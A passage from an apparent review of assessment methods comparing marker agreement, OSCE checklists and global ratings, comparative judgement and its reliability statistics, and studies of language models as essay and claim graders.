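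Shay also distinguishes agreement from consensus. Suppose two markers each give a thesis 65%, but one thinks it is original and badly organised, while the other thinks it is well organised and unoriginal. Their marks would count as agreement in a reliability coefficient, but a short discussion would reveal that they disagree about the thesis's strengths and weaknesses.

Discussion may not resolve disagreements between markers. Yvonne Reed and her colleagues studied why three markers had given different marks to the same postgraduate research reports. They found from the markers' written comments that the three shared many criteria but weighted them differently, and that one criterion, the writer's "voice", had four possible meanings. The department wrote new descriptions of each band of marks but still couldn't settle how much a student's use of language should count or what part "voice"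 should play. Graaff and colleagues call such conversations "immensely time-consuming" and say they can harden a conflict as easily as resolve it. Academics also have little incentive to hold them, since the work does not usually count in performance appraisals.

Supervisors often know about a student's illness or persistence as well as the thesis, and Graaff and colleagues argue that this knowledge already influences marks, without any written criteria. In their experience, examination committees often decide borderline cases after someone remarks that a student was lazy or that her mother had died. Discussion allows a committee to take a bereavement into account, which a blind second marker could not. But another student with the same average and the same loss gets no help if nobody in the room knows about it, or if the only person who does is too junior to speak up.

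## Checklists and global ratings in clinical skills examinations

Medical schools once gave their examiners similar discretion. A student saw a patient on a ward, senior doctors questioned her about the case, and her mark depended partly on which patient and which doctors she got. In the 1970s Ronald Harden and his colleagues in Dundee designed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to remove much of that luck.

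Newble (2004), in *Techniques for Measuring Clinical Competence*, describes the conventional form of the clinical skills examination. Students rotate through stations, usually spending five to ten minutes at each. At every station they perform a set clinical task while one or two examiners score them on a structured marking sheet. Many stations use a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case to every student. In some versions the standardised patient also does the marking.

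The examiner may use a checklist or a global rating scale. On a checklist, the examiner records whether the student did particular things, such as asking when the pain started. On a global rating scale, the examiner judges how good the performance was, either overall or on a few broad aspects such as organisation. A global rating is close to holistic scoring, and a checklist is an analytic rubric that requires much less judgement from the examiner.

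### Objectivity and objectification

Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991), in *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, questioned whether checklists deserved their reputation. They distinguished objectivity, the goal of scores free from subjective influences, from "objectification", their term for techniques used to reduce measurement error. They reviewed studies comparing subjective and objectified methods and concluded that the objectified ones were not inherently more reliable. They also warned that such methods could trivialise an examination's content and harm how students study. In a companion paper, Norman, van der Vleuten and de Graaff (1991) analysed the consequences for validity, efficiency, students and teachers.

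Checklist scores can be unreliable even though a checklist leaves the examiner little to decide, because examiners are only one source of error. *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (Chumley, 2008) gives the example of two counselling stations, one with a smoker and one with a patient who wants to lose weight. A student who knows about tobacco dependence but little about diet may do well at the first and badly at the second. As with essay topics, the two scores would be a poor measure of her general counselling skill even if her examiners agreed on every tick.

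Checklists written by panels can end up with trivial items. Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, notes that doctors often disagree about what to include and how to weight each item. Chumley argues that the finished list therefore contains only items that everyone accepts, and that many of these, such as asking when the symptoms started, require no knowledge of the disease. A student can then prepare by memorising questions that suit almost any patient.

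### Surgeons' ratings against checklists

In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) tested the two formats on 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed operative procedures on models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons scored them at each station. One completed a checklist for the task and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

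Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for global ratings given alone, and 0.89 for global ratings given after a checklist. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the checklists would have needed about 12 stations to reach 0.85, which would have added an hour of testing for each resident.

The global ratings also did better on validity. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Combining both surgeons' global ratings accounted for 73%, not significantly more than either set alone. Regehr and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operative outcomes.

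Level of training is an imperfect criterion because a surgeon who recognised a senior resident, or guessed his seniority from his manner, might have rated him higher for that reason. A checklist leaves less room for this. The evaluations of the outcomes are a better check, if the evaluators didn't know whose work they were judging.

In an earlier comparison, *The Risks of Thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996), examiners assessed 39 students with detailed checklists and another 57, at the same stations, with only a single global rating per station. The two formats had the same reliability between raters and between stations, and their scores correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

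### Why an experienced doctor can lose points

Suppose a station presents a tired, irritable man, and the checklist has 20 items worth a point each. A student works through a memorised set of questions, covers 16 items and scores 80%. An experienced doctor hears early on that the man wakes at four every morning and no longer enjoys anything, and she suspects depression. She asks about suicidal thoughts, alcohol and past episodes of mania, but skips his bowels and his recent travel. She covers 11 items and scores 55%. With a pass mark of 60%, she fails because she loses a point for each question she had good reason to skip.

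A checklist can also give the same credit to students whose reasoning differs in quality. In another of Chumley's examples, two students ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggests migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get credit for the same items, though a doctor watching could tell the difference.

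*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-practice residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each did two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with standardised patients. The practising doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

One way to make a checklist reward expertise would be to add the things experts do. To identify these, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, coded every utterance in videotaped interviews by students and practising doctors. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the doctors'. The doctors made more use of other utterances, such as empathic comments, information and summaries, but the groups differed significantly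 only in their pattern of summary statements. The researchers wanted examiners to credit these other kinds of utterance, but they concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count and classify.

The 1999 result came to be treated almost as settled, although it was based on two stations in one specialty. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are Rating Scales Really Better Than Checklists for Measuring Increasing Levels of Expertise?*, re-examined it with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Over three administrations of a nine-station test, only one of the 27 stations showed the expected pattern, in which ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

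These findings may be compatible. Residents could become both more thorough and better at reasoning, and only later start to take shortcuts. In the earlier invented example, the two components would then correlate positively among trainees but negatively in a group that included experienced doctors. Wood and Pugh tested no practising doctors, so their study can't show whether this happens. If it does, a checklist could compare final-year students fairly but be a poor basis for deciding whether an experienced doctor should keep her licence.

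### Agreement between raters, items and stations

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, pooled results from 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. All the studies used both formats in simulations, for instance on manikins or virtual-reality devices. The review keeps apart three kinds of consistency that people often call "reliability" without saying which they mean:

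| What varies | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who score the same performance | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the same scale | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings. This counts against the belief that checklists make scoring much more consistent, and also against some critics' claim that checklists seem objective but have hardly any reliability.

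The difference in how strongly items correlate is harder to interpret. The global scales averaged about six items and the checklists about 19. At those lengths, the pooled figures imply a typical correlation of about 0.66 between two items on a global scale and only 0.09 between two checklist items. The global items may correlate because they all reflect one underlying competence, or because an examiner who forms a good overall impression marks the trainee up on everything (a halo effect). There is no particular reason to expect checklist items to correlate, since a trainee who washes his hands may still forget to ask about allergies.

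Consistency across stations matters most when a school wants to generalise about a student. An examination with a reliability of 0.69 would need about 80% more stations to reach 0.80, though the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap. Nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale throughout but a new checklist for each task, and Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains at least part of the gap. They also mention another review, of OSCEs, in which global ratings were less consistent across stations than in their own review.

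On validity, checklists and global scales usually distinguished levels of training about equally well. When one did better, it was generally the global scale. The pooled correlation between the formats was 0.76, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both, so one score could easily have influenced the other. The review also mainly covers technical tasks such as surgery and endoscopy, so it is a weak test of the penalty that Hodges and colleagues found in interviews.

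Results vary widely between checklists. *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* reports agreement of only 0.30 on whether residents performed checklist actions correctly and 0.39 on whether they performed them in time. Both ratings require judgement, although the checklist looks like a list of facts. In the same study of 144 residents, the global scale correlated at 0.27 with a knowledge test and the checklist at 0.14. Measurement error in the checklist probably explains some of that difference. If the checklist's reliability was around 0.35, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.14.

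*Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, on simulated emergencies in children, found agreement above 0.9 for both formats and stressed careful design and rater training. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. However, the checklist items had five levels instead of yes or no, which makes it much more like a set of global ratings.

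### Better checklists

Some complaints about checklists are really about long ones. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with six standardised-patient cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that helped decide between competing diagnoses. The researchers then compared scores from the full lists with scores from the selected items for 155 final-year students in Chicago.

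The standardised patients recorded the selected items more accurately than the full lists, with a kappa of 0.84 against 0.75, and internal consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.92. Yudkowsky and colleagues have a good argument that the narrower score was also more valid, because students can perform the routine items they removed without thinking. Those items added construct-irrelevant variance, and removing them did not leave out part of clinical reasoning. But most of their evidence is internal to the test. They didn't show that students with higher scores on the short lists went on to make better diagnoses.

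Choosing better checklist items improved reliability across cases only slightly, not enough to make up for having only six cases. The generalisability coefficient, which here estimates how consistent the scores would be with new cases, was 0.504 with the long lists and 0.533 with the short ones. To reach 0.80, the examination would need about 24 cases with the long lists or 21 with the short ones.

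Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) complain in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that much of the literature still treats checklists as lists of yes-or-no items. In the final-year examination they studied, a station typically has 13 items, some of which cover a group of actions. An examiner may give full credit for a blood pressure reading within 5% of the correct value and partial credit for one within 10%. Important items are worth more points.

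That examination also uses global ratings to set the pass mark. Each examiner fills in the checklist and gives an overall grade from 0 to 4, where 1 means borderline. The school fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from grades, and uses the predicted score for a borderline student as the pass mark. If the line is 45 + 10 × grade, students need a checklist score of 55 to pass.

Homer and colleagues rescored the results with simpler weights. Eight candidates, or 3%, got a different decision about whether they had to sit a further 12 stations. That would be around 30% of the borderline candidates, if these make up a tenth of the year. The original weights gave slightly higher reliability and matched the overall grades better. If the item writers and examiners had the same priorities, one would expect a better match whether or not those priorities were right. The results do show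 that a checklist contains a lot of judgement, most of it exercised before the examination starts.

### Many observations instead of one standard examination

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, argue that reliability depends on sampling, not on structure or standardisation. With Marjan Govaerts and other colleagues, they developed this idea into programmatic assessment. Supervisors observe a trainee many times in ordinary work, and each gives a judgement and written comments. No single observation decides whether the trainee passes. Each observation is used mainly as feedback at the time, and a committee later makes the important decisions from the whole record. Supervisors do not have to agree, because one may have noticed something that another missed.

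Invented figures make the statistical part of the argument easy to check. Suppose that of 100 units of variance in a single rating, 20 reflect the trainee's competence, 30 the particular case and 50 the supervisor's personal view of that trainee.

| Observations, each of a new case | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 16 by the same supervisor | 0.28 |
| 16 by different supervisors | 0.80 |
| 6 by supervisors who always agree | 0.80 |

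Ratings from sixteen quite inconsistent supervisors are as reliable as ratings from six who always agree. Reliability therefore depends partly on standardisation, which cuts the number of observations needed from 16 to 6. But even if supervisors agreed perfectly, the reliability of a single observation would be only 0.40. If making supervisors agree means restricting them to trivial items, and they already work beside the trainee, collecting ten more observations may be the better option.

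Driessen, van der Vleuten and colleagues (2005), in *The use of qualitative research criteria for portfolio assessment*, take the argument further for portfolios. They accept that stricter criteria and more prescribed content would improve agreement, but think this would destroy the flexibility and personal character that make portfolios worth having. So they judged their procedure by the standards of qualitative research instead of by reliability. Those standards are close to the ones Moss proposed.

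Psychometricians can accept most of this and still want to treat some disagreement as error. If a supervisor rates everybody half a point lower than his colleagues do, that difference reveals nothing about a particular trainee. If he rates enough people, a school can estimate his severity and correct for it while keeping his comments. More observations won't help if trainees choose their own supervisors and all choose lenient ones, or if the whole hospital mistakes confidence for competence. The committee that reads the record can also defer to its senior member, as some of the portfolio readers in Connecticut seem to have done.

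Regehr and colleagues recommended global scales only for expert raters. Ilgen and colleagues think global scales may require more rater training than checklists, although fewer than half of the studies they reviewed described any training and hardly any reported whether it worked. Expert time is also expensive. An OSCE with 200 students and twelve 10-minute stations takes 400 hours of examining, and a standardised patient with a checklist can do much of it without a doctor in the room.

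Checklists are the right instrument for some tasks. Chumley, who wants to abandon or rethink them for most of the OSCE, considers them ideal for skills that require the same steps every time, such as starting an intravenous line. They also suit steps that protect the patient, such as asking about a penicillin allergy. High marks for clinical reasoning should not let a trainee pass if she leaves out such a step.

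A large collection of free judgements might miss this. Suppose she forgets to ask about allergies in one consultation out of ten. Over 16 observed consultations, there is an 81% chance that she forgets at least once. If supervisors notice only half of such omissions when nothing prompts them to look, the chance that the record mentions any falls to 56%. A single tick-box for whether she asked about allergies would recover most of that difference and leave the supervisor free to judge everything else.

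## Comparative judgement: reliable scores without a rubric

A tick-box works for the allergy question because an examiner can say in advance exactly what the trainee should do. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that no list of criteria can do this for complex open-ended work such as essays and designs. A list passes his test only if nobody can find or create a clearly outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't of high quality. Sadler reported that experienced markers often notice works of one kind or the other.

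One problem with rubrics is that they list only a sample of the possible criteria. Rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. Other criteria emerge only as the marker reads. For example, an essay may stand out because it shows that the set question rests on a mistake, a strength the rubric doesn't mention. Rewarding this would break the implicit promise to students that only the published criteria count, but ignoring it would mean giving a grade the marker believes is wrong.

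Adding up the ratings can also give a misleading score. A marker may think an essay that barely addresses the question deserves no credit for neat presentation, but a sum gives it credit anyway. A sum also ignores interactions between criteria, and even six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact.

According to Sadler, markers commonly get round this by adjusting the ratings until the total matches their overall impression. Agreement between such totals is weak evidence that the rubric guided the markers.

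Sadler drew on conversations with academics and did not count how often these things happen, so his account shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. He also set aside tasks where quality depends only on a few measurable criteria, such as correctness and efficiency. He didn't think the weaknesses of lists justified traditional holistic marking, in which markers drift towards leniency or severity and a run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse.

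### Choosing between two pieces

In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two pieces of work and says which is better, without using the list or the marking scale. A statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in the 1920s to measure perceptions and attitudes. Alastair Pollitt, who had directed research at the examining body Cambridge Assessment, proposed it in 2004 as an alternative to marking. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) repeats his argument that marking by adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity.

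Pollitt also argued on statistical grounds that a judge's own standard "cancels out" when she compares two performances (quoted in Kimbell, 2021, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*). A severe judge and a lenient one may disagree about how good two essays are, but they can still agree on which is better.

The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each piece a quality value, here a for piece A and b for piece B:

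probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

The constant e is about 2.718. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 2.718/3.718, or 0.73. The software starts from the judges' decisions and looks for the values that make those decisions most probable. The model can also compare two pieces that no judge has compared directly. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B, and 2 to 1 that B beats C, the model puts the odds that A beats C at 4 to 1.

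Comparison removes differences in judges' severity but not in their taste. A judge who takes a point off everything changes a and b equally, so the difference between them stays the same. But if she adds a point for humour and only one essay is funny, the difference changes. Comparison would not have made Diederich's 53 readers agree, because their correlation of 0.31 was already unaffected by how severe each reader was overall. It might have helped with readers whose standards drifted as they worked.

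Kimbell describes the first large trial, which was part of a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Six researchers first compared 20 paper portfolios in design and technology. Their ranking correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from an earlier project, but they kept having to wait for each other's portfolios. The project then put 357 digital portfolios online, each representing seven hours of a pupil's work. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers from participating schools, made 3,416 comparisons, covering fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. Each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons on average.

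### What the reliability figure describes

Researchers usually report the scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

The standard error is the model's estimate of how imprecise a score is. If the scores have a variance of 4.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.5, SSR is (4.5 − 0.5)/4.5, or 0.89.

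This figure describes the judges' combined ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula gives roughly this value when each essay is compared 20 times in random pairings and the true quality values have a standard deviation of 2. Under the same assumptions, two judges who saw the same random pair would choose the same winner only 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Combining the judges' decisions averages out much of this disagreement.

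With enough comparisons, SSR can approach 1 even if individuals hardly agree. Suppose 52% of people prefer one coffee to another. If enough people compare them, the same coffee will nearly always win, but any two people will agree about half the time. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) describe similar studies in which members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons, but SSR stayed below 0.8, possibly because people like different foods.

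SSR can also overstate reliability when there are few judges, because the model treats every decision as separate evidence even when one person makes hundreds of them. If one judge who strongly prefers long essays made all the comparisons, SSR could be very high even if nobody else shared her view. Splitting the judges into two groups and correlating their scores is a better check, because it shows whether different people produce the same order. The company No More Marking, in its guidance page *Reliability*, therefore calls SSR "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends reporting agreement between groups of judges alongside it.

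Kinnear and colleagues calculated both figures for 101 sets of comparisons. The median was 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for the correlation between split groups. The split-group figure is too low for the full panel because each half has only half the data, and the Spearman–Brown formula would raise it to 0.88. In most cases, then, the high reliability was real. The worst exception was a set with nine novice judges, an SSR of 0.76 and a correlation of only 0.26 between the halves.

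SSR rises mainly with the number of comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues recommend that each piece appear in at least 20 comparisons, and that researchers aim for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They also report an earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments by San Verhavert and colleagues (2019), which suggested that a reliability of 0.70 needs 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 needs 26 to 37.

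### High reliability from coin tosses

Pollitt's own figures were far higher. *Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) presented the method as able to produce extremely reliable results. Barber's *Five go marking an exam question* reports that Pollitt and others claimed reliabilities typically above 0.93 from 9 to 12 rounds of judging, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional mark schemes. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

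These assessments used adaptive pairing, in which software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. In the first four rounds of the Goldsmiths trial, the software paired portfolios that had won about equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it looked for pairs in which one portfolio was about a 2-to-1 favourite. The information in a comparison is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the first piece wins. This is greatest when the pieces are equal, at 0.25, but a 2-to-1 pairing still provides about 90% of that maximum.

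This gain is real but too small to explain the difference. Suppose 12 random comparisons per essay give a reliability of 0.70, in line with Verhavert and colleagues' guideline. If quality is normally distributed, replacing all 12 with perfectly matched pairs would raise reliability only to about 0.78. The work of Pollitt's pupils may have varied more in quality, which would also raise reliability, but there was another reason for the difference.

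Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment simulated the procedure in 2015 and found that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate SSR. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that SSR could exceed 0.8 even with random data.

In an extreme example, judges compare eight essays in four pairs and decide each pair by tossing a coin. From then on, the software pairs the four winners only with each other and the four losers only with each other, so no loser can ever beat a winner, however many more coins the judges toss. The Bradley–Terry model then places the winners infinitely far above the losers on the evidence of four coin tosses. With random pairing, the judges would keep comparing losers with winners, the losers would win half the time, and the gap would shrink towards zero.

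Real adaptive software mixes the pieces more than this and limits extreme estimates, but luck in the early rounds can still spread the scores out. The SSR formula counts this extra spread as true differences in quality.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) examined the question using real rather than simulated judgements. Kinnear and colleagues cite Bramley and Vitello's work as the reason many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing. In Kinnear and colleagues' own collection, 19 adaptive sessions had a mean SSR of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for 32 non-adaptive sessions in the same range of comparisons per piece. They excluded the adaptive sessions from their analysis of what makes scores reliable.

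The company behind the Goldsmiths software changed its algorithm, and Kimbell says its developers presented the new version in 2018. Another remedy is to compare each new piece with reference pieces that judges have already scored, so that luck in the new comparisons can't move the reference pieces apart. But *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive and Swiss pairing can still greatly increase the bias in the scores, that current corrections do not deal with this bias, and that it may even affect the order of the pieces.

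### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Comparative judgement is still highly reliable when essays are paired at random, but much of this reliability comes from repeated reading. If 100 essays each appear in 20 comparisons, judges make 1,000 decisions and read each essay 20 times. Even if a judge spends half as long on each reading as a marker would, the same time would allow ten independent markings of every essay. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten markers with individual reliabilities of 0.50 would have a combined reliability of 0.91, the same as Kinnear and colleagues' median SSR.

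*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* examines this possibility using 150 essays of about 500 words each from an English school examination. Two separate groups of examiners had compared the essays, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs, and other examiners had marked them. Having more than one marker makes this the right kind of test, because setting 20 comparisons against one person's mark would mostly show that 20 readings are better than one.

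The case for comparative judgement is strongest for qualities that people recognise more easily than they define. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) reviews its use in education, where Ian Jones and others have applied it to conceptual understanding in mathematics. For example, a judge can read two pupils' explanations of what a fraction is and choose the one that shows better understanding, whereas a conventional test might ask pupils to add fractions. In one study that Kinnear and colleagues describe, two separate groups of experts judged the same mathematics scripts so that the researchers could correlate the groups' scores and test whether the judgements depended on who was in the group.

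To find out whether the shared judgement is about mathematics, researchers need other evidence, such as existing tests or teachers' marks. In Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters* (2022), Tim Gill compared comparative-judgement results with marks. Such correlations are hard to interpret on their own. If marks have a reliability of 0.70 and comparative scores 0.90, and their errors are unrelated, the two would correlate at only √(0.70 × 0.90), or 0.79, even if they measured the same quality. A correlation of 0.60 would show that they measured partly different things, but not which was closer to the construct. The 0.89 from the first Goldsmiths trial has a similar limit, because both orders came from people who might have valued the same things for the wrong reasons.

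The editorial *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* describes the score as reflecting the assessors' "shared consensus", and cites studies by Ian Jones, Tine van Daal and their colleagues. If the assessors notice different relevant features, that consensus can cover more of the construct than any one of them does.

Researchers can ask judges to explain their choices to find out what their consensus is based on. The scores are better supported if judges mostly mention argument and evidence rather than handwriting. But these explanations may be incomplete. In Sadler's account of holistic marking, judges decide first and explain afterwards, and they may be unable to put some of what they know into words. They may also be unaware that neat handwriting influenced them.

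Pooling comparisons can't remove a preference that all the judges share, just as averaging marks didn't remove the readers' liking for long essays. If every judge favours neat handwriting enough to add 0.67 to an essay's quality value, the neater of two equally good essays will win about two-thirds of the time, and this advantage will count as true variance in the SSR.

Statistical quality control can narrow the consensus too. Whitehouse and Pollitt explain that the software can identify "misfitting" judges, whose decisions often go against the model's predictions, during judging. Removing such a judge carries the same risk as discarding an outlying mark. Removal helps if she is clicking at random, but not if she is the only one who notices that several polished essays are factually wrong. The software can also flag misfitting scripts, which beat strong scripts and lose to weak ones. Such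 a script could be read at greater length, as Schutz and Moss wanted for portfolios that support more than one conclusion.

### Explaining a score

Comparative judgement can produce reliable scores without restricting what judges consider. This weakens the case for a trade-off between reliability and validity, although it doesn't prove that the broader judgements are valid. The method needs many readings to be reliable, and its results are harder to explain to the person judged.

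If a student fails and asks why, the school can tell her that her essay lost 13 of its 20 comparisons and show her how strong the other essays were. It can't point to a criterion on which she lost marks, because the judges didn't give marks. No single judge can explain the whole result either, since some may have disliked her argument and others her style.

Her score is also relative to the other work in the pool. The software sets the average at about zero, so if every student improved by the same amount, no score would change. To apply a fixed standard, a school has to include work it has already graded, such as essays from a previous year. It could then tell the student that her essay ranked below last year's borderline pass and let her read both. She would see where she stands, but would have to work out the reasons herself.

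A rubric gives a student more to argue with, but its ratings may not explain the grade. If the marker chose the grade first and then adjusted the ratings to fit, a 2 for organisation may not reflect how well the work was organised. Sadler thought that such schemes create "a veil of rigour" that makes it difficult for students to question the result. A school that uses comparative judgement at least doesn't have to pretend that a formula produced the grade.

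Sadler's own proposal was to teach students to judge. They would read several responses to a task they had attempted themselves, including an anonymous one by the teacher, decide how good each was and explain why. This could help a class understand its teachers' standards before the next assignment. But a candidate who has just failed a licensing exam needs to know why she failed. The examining body could ask judges to write a sentence or two about each essay near the pass mark, but the model combines only the judges' choices, so the body would have to send her each judge's reasons separately, and they might conflict.

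## Language models as graders: consistent verdicts and missed changes in quality

Comparative judgement makes scores reliable by averaging out the judges' disagreements. A computer program with a fixed formula needs no averaging because it gives the same essay the same score every time. Its reliability across repeated scorings is therefore perfect, even if the formula is bad.

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built an early essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s. He distinguished the intrinsic qualities that readers care about, which he called "trins", from measurable features that tend to accompany them, which he called "proxes". For example, his program could not assess a writer's choice of words, so it measured their length instead. Page used regression to weight these features so that they best predicted human readers' scores. This works only while the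 proxes correlate with the trins, as in the invented checklist example, where the checklist did well when ρ was 0.8. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to produce essays that had the proxes without the trins. In 2014, he and a group of students built a generator that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words, and commercial scoring engines gave its essays high marks.

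### Language models as essay markers

A user can give a language model an essay and a rubric and ask for a score, without supplying a list of features. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, whether it scores a pupil's essay or another model's answer.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five openly available models on almost 40,000 essays, without training them on any of the essays. They measured agreement with the human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1, reached 0.60 on school essays with a single holistic score, but only 0.32 and 0.41 on two collections of learners' essays with separate scores for traits such as grammar and organisation. Newer models may do better.

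More detailed instructions did not always help. Giving Llama the full rubric instead of only the scale raised its agreement on the holistic task from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered it on the two analytic tasks, in one case from 0.32 to 0.24.

Severity explains part of the low agreement. One model scored the school essays an average of 1.47 points below the human raters on a six-point scale. If a model's scores correlate with human scores at 0.70 and both have a standard deviation of one point, weighted kappa is 0.70 when the averages match but 0.47 when the model's average is one point lower. Kucia and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the difference in averages from a small sample of human scores and correcting for it.

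*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that models may differ from human raters on learners' essays because the raters compared each essay with other learners' work, while a model applies the rubric's words literally. The models came closest to the raters where a score level described something visible in the text. Elsewhere they erred in the same direction, perhaps because of similar training or a reluctance to award top scores. Models that share such an error will agree with one another even where their scores are wrong.

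In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) show that a model can score consistently without scoring accurately. They had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score 996 short science answers three times. The reliability of each model's three-run average was between 0.977 and 0.992, but when they converted the averages to pass or fail, kappa with the official labels was only 0.49 to 0.59. GPT matched the labels best, although DeepSeek's scores were the most repeatable.

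Combining all nine runs didn't help, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. The combined score had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.59 for GPT alone. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the pass mark, which Zhao and Li fixed in advance. It was too high for the strictest model, which passed only half of the answers that were officially correct.

### Testing whether a verdict moves when it should

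Official labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not whether it responds to the quality it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test this by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes. They define two probabilities:

S (invariance) = probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the quality unchanged

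R (sensitivity) = probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the quality

A good judge needs both S and R to be high. A judge that passes every text never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 and its R is 0, and it would do perfectly on any test that only checks for stability. If a judge reverses its verdict after every edit, S is 0 and R is 1. Both judges are useless, but each averages 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting S and R separately.

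Their construct is overclaiming in scientific statements, which means asserting more than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." One kind of edit widens its scope, for example by changing "this river basin" to "all river basins". Another strengthens the claim without widening it, for example by deleting "may". For comparison, other edits change only the formatting, the order of the clauses or the level of formality.

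One family of models wrote the edits and a second checked them. Three people then read each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs where the majority agreed with the intended effect of the edit. This left 246 pairs in which the verdict should change and 96 in which it should not. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences, and the study covered four domains.

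| Judge | S | R | Same grade when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (S) but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered (R). They did respond to the content to some extent, since a judge that changed its verdict at random 5.5% of the time would have the same S but an R of only 0.055.

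Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge and the least repeatable. It gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, but it detected six times as many real changes as Llama 4 Scout, which repeated its grade 97% of the time. Part of this contrast may come from the grading scale, because a judge that uses many different grades is more likely to give a slightly different one the next time. Random variation can't explain Haiku's high R, because it would also have changed the verdicts after harmless edits.

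The high average for S is partly a result of the design. Chen and colleagues turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen to keep S at or above 0.90. A different cut-off could have raised R but lowered S. The study therefore mainly shows that the judges have little sensitivity left when they are required to be stable.

That S also covers fewer kinds of edit than planned. The study dropped two kinds that lengthened the sentence because the annotators didn't agree that they left the claim unchanged. It therefore can't show whether these judges have one of the best-known weaknesses of automated scoring, susceptibility to padding.

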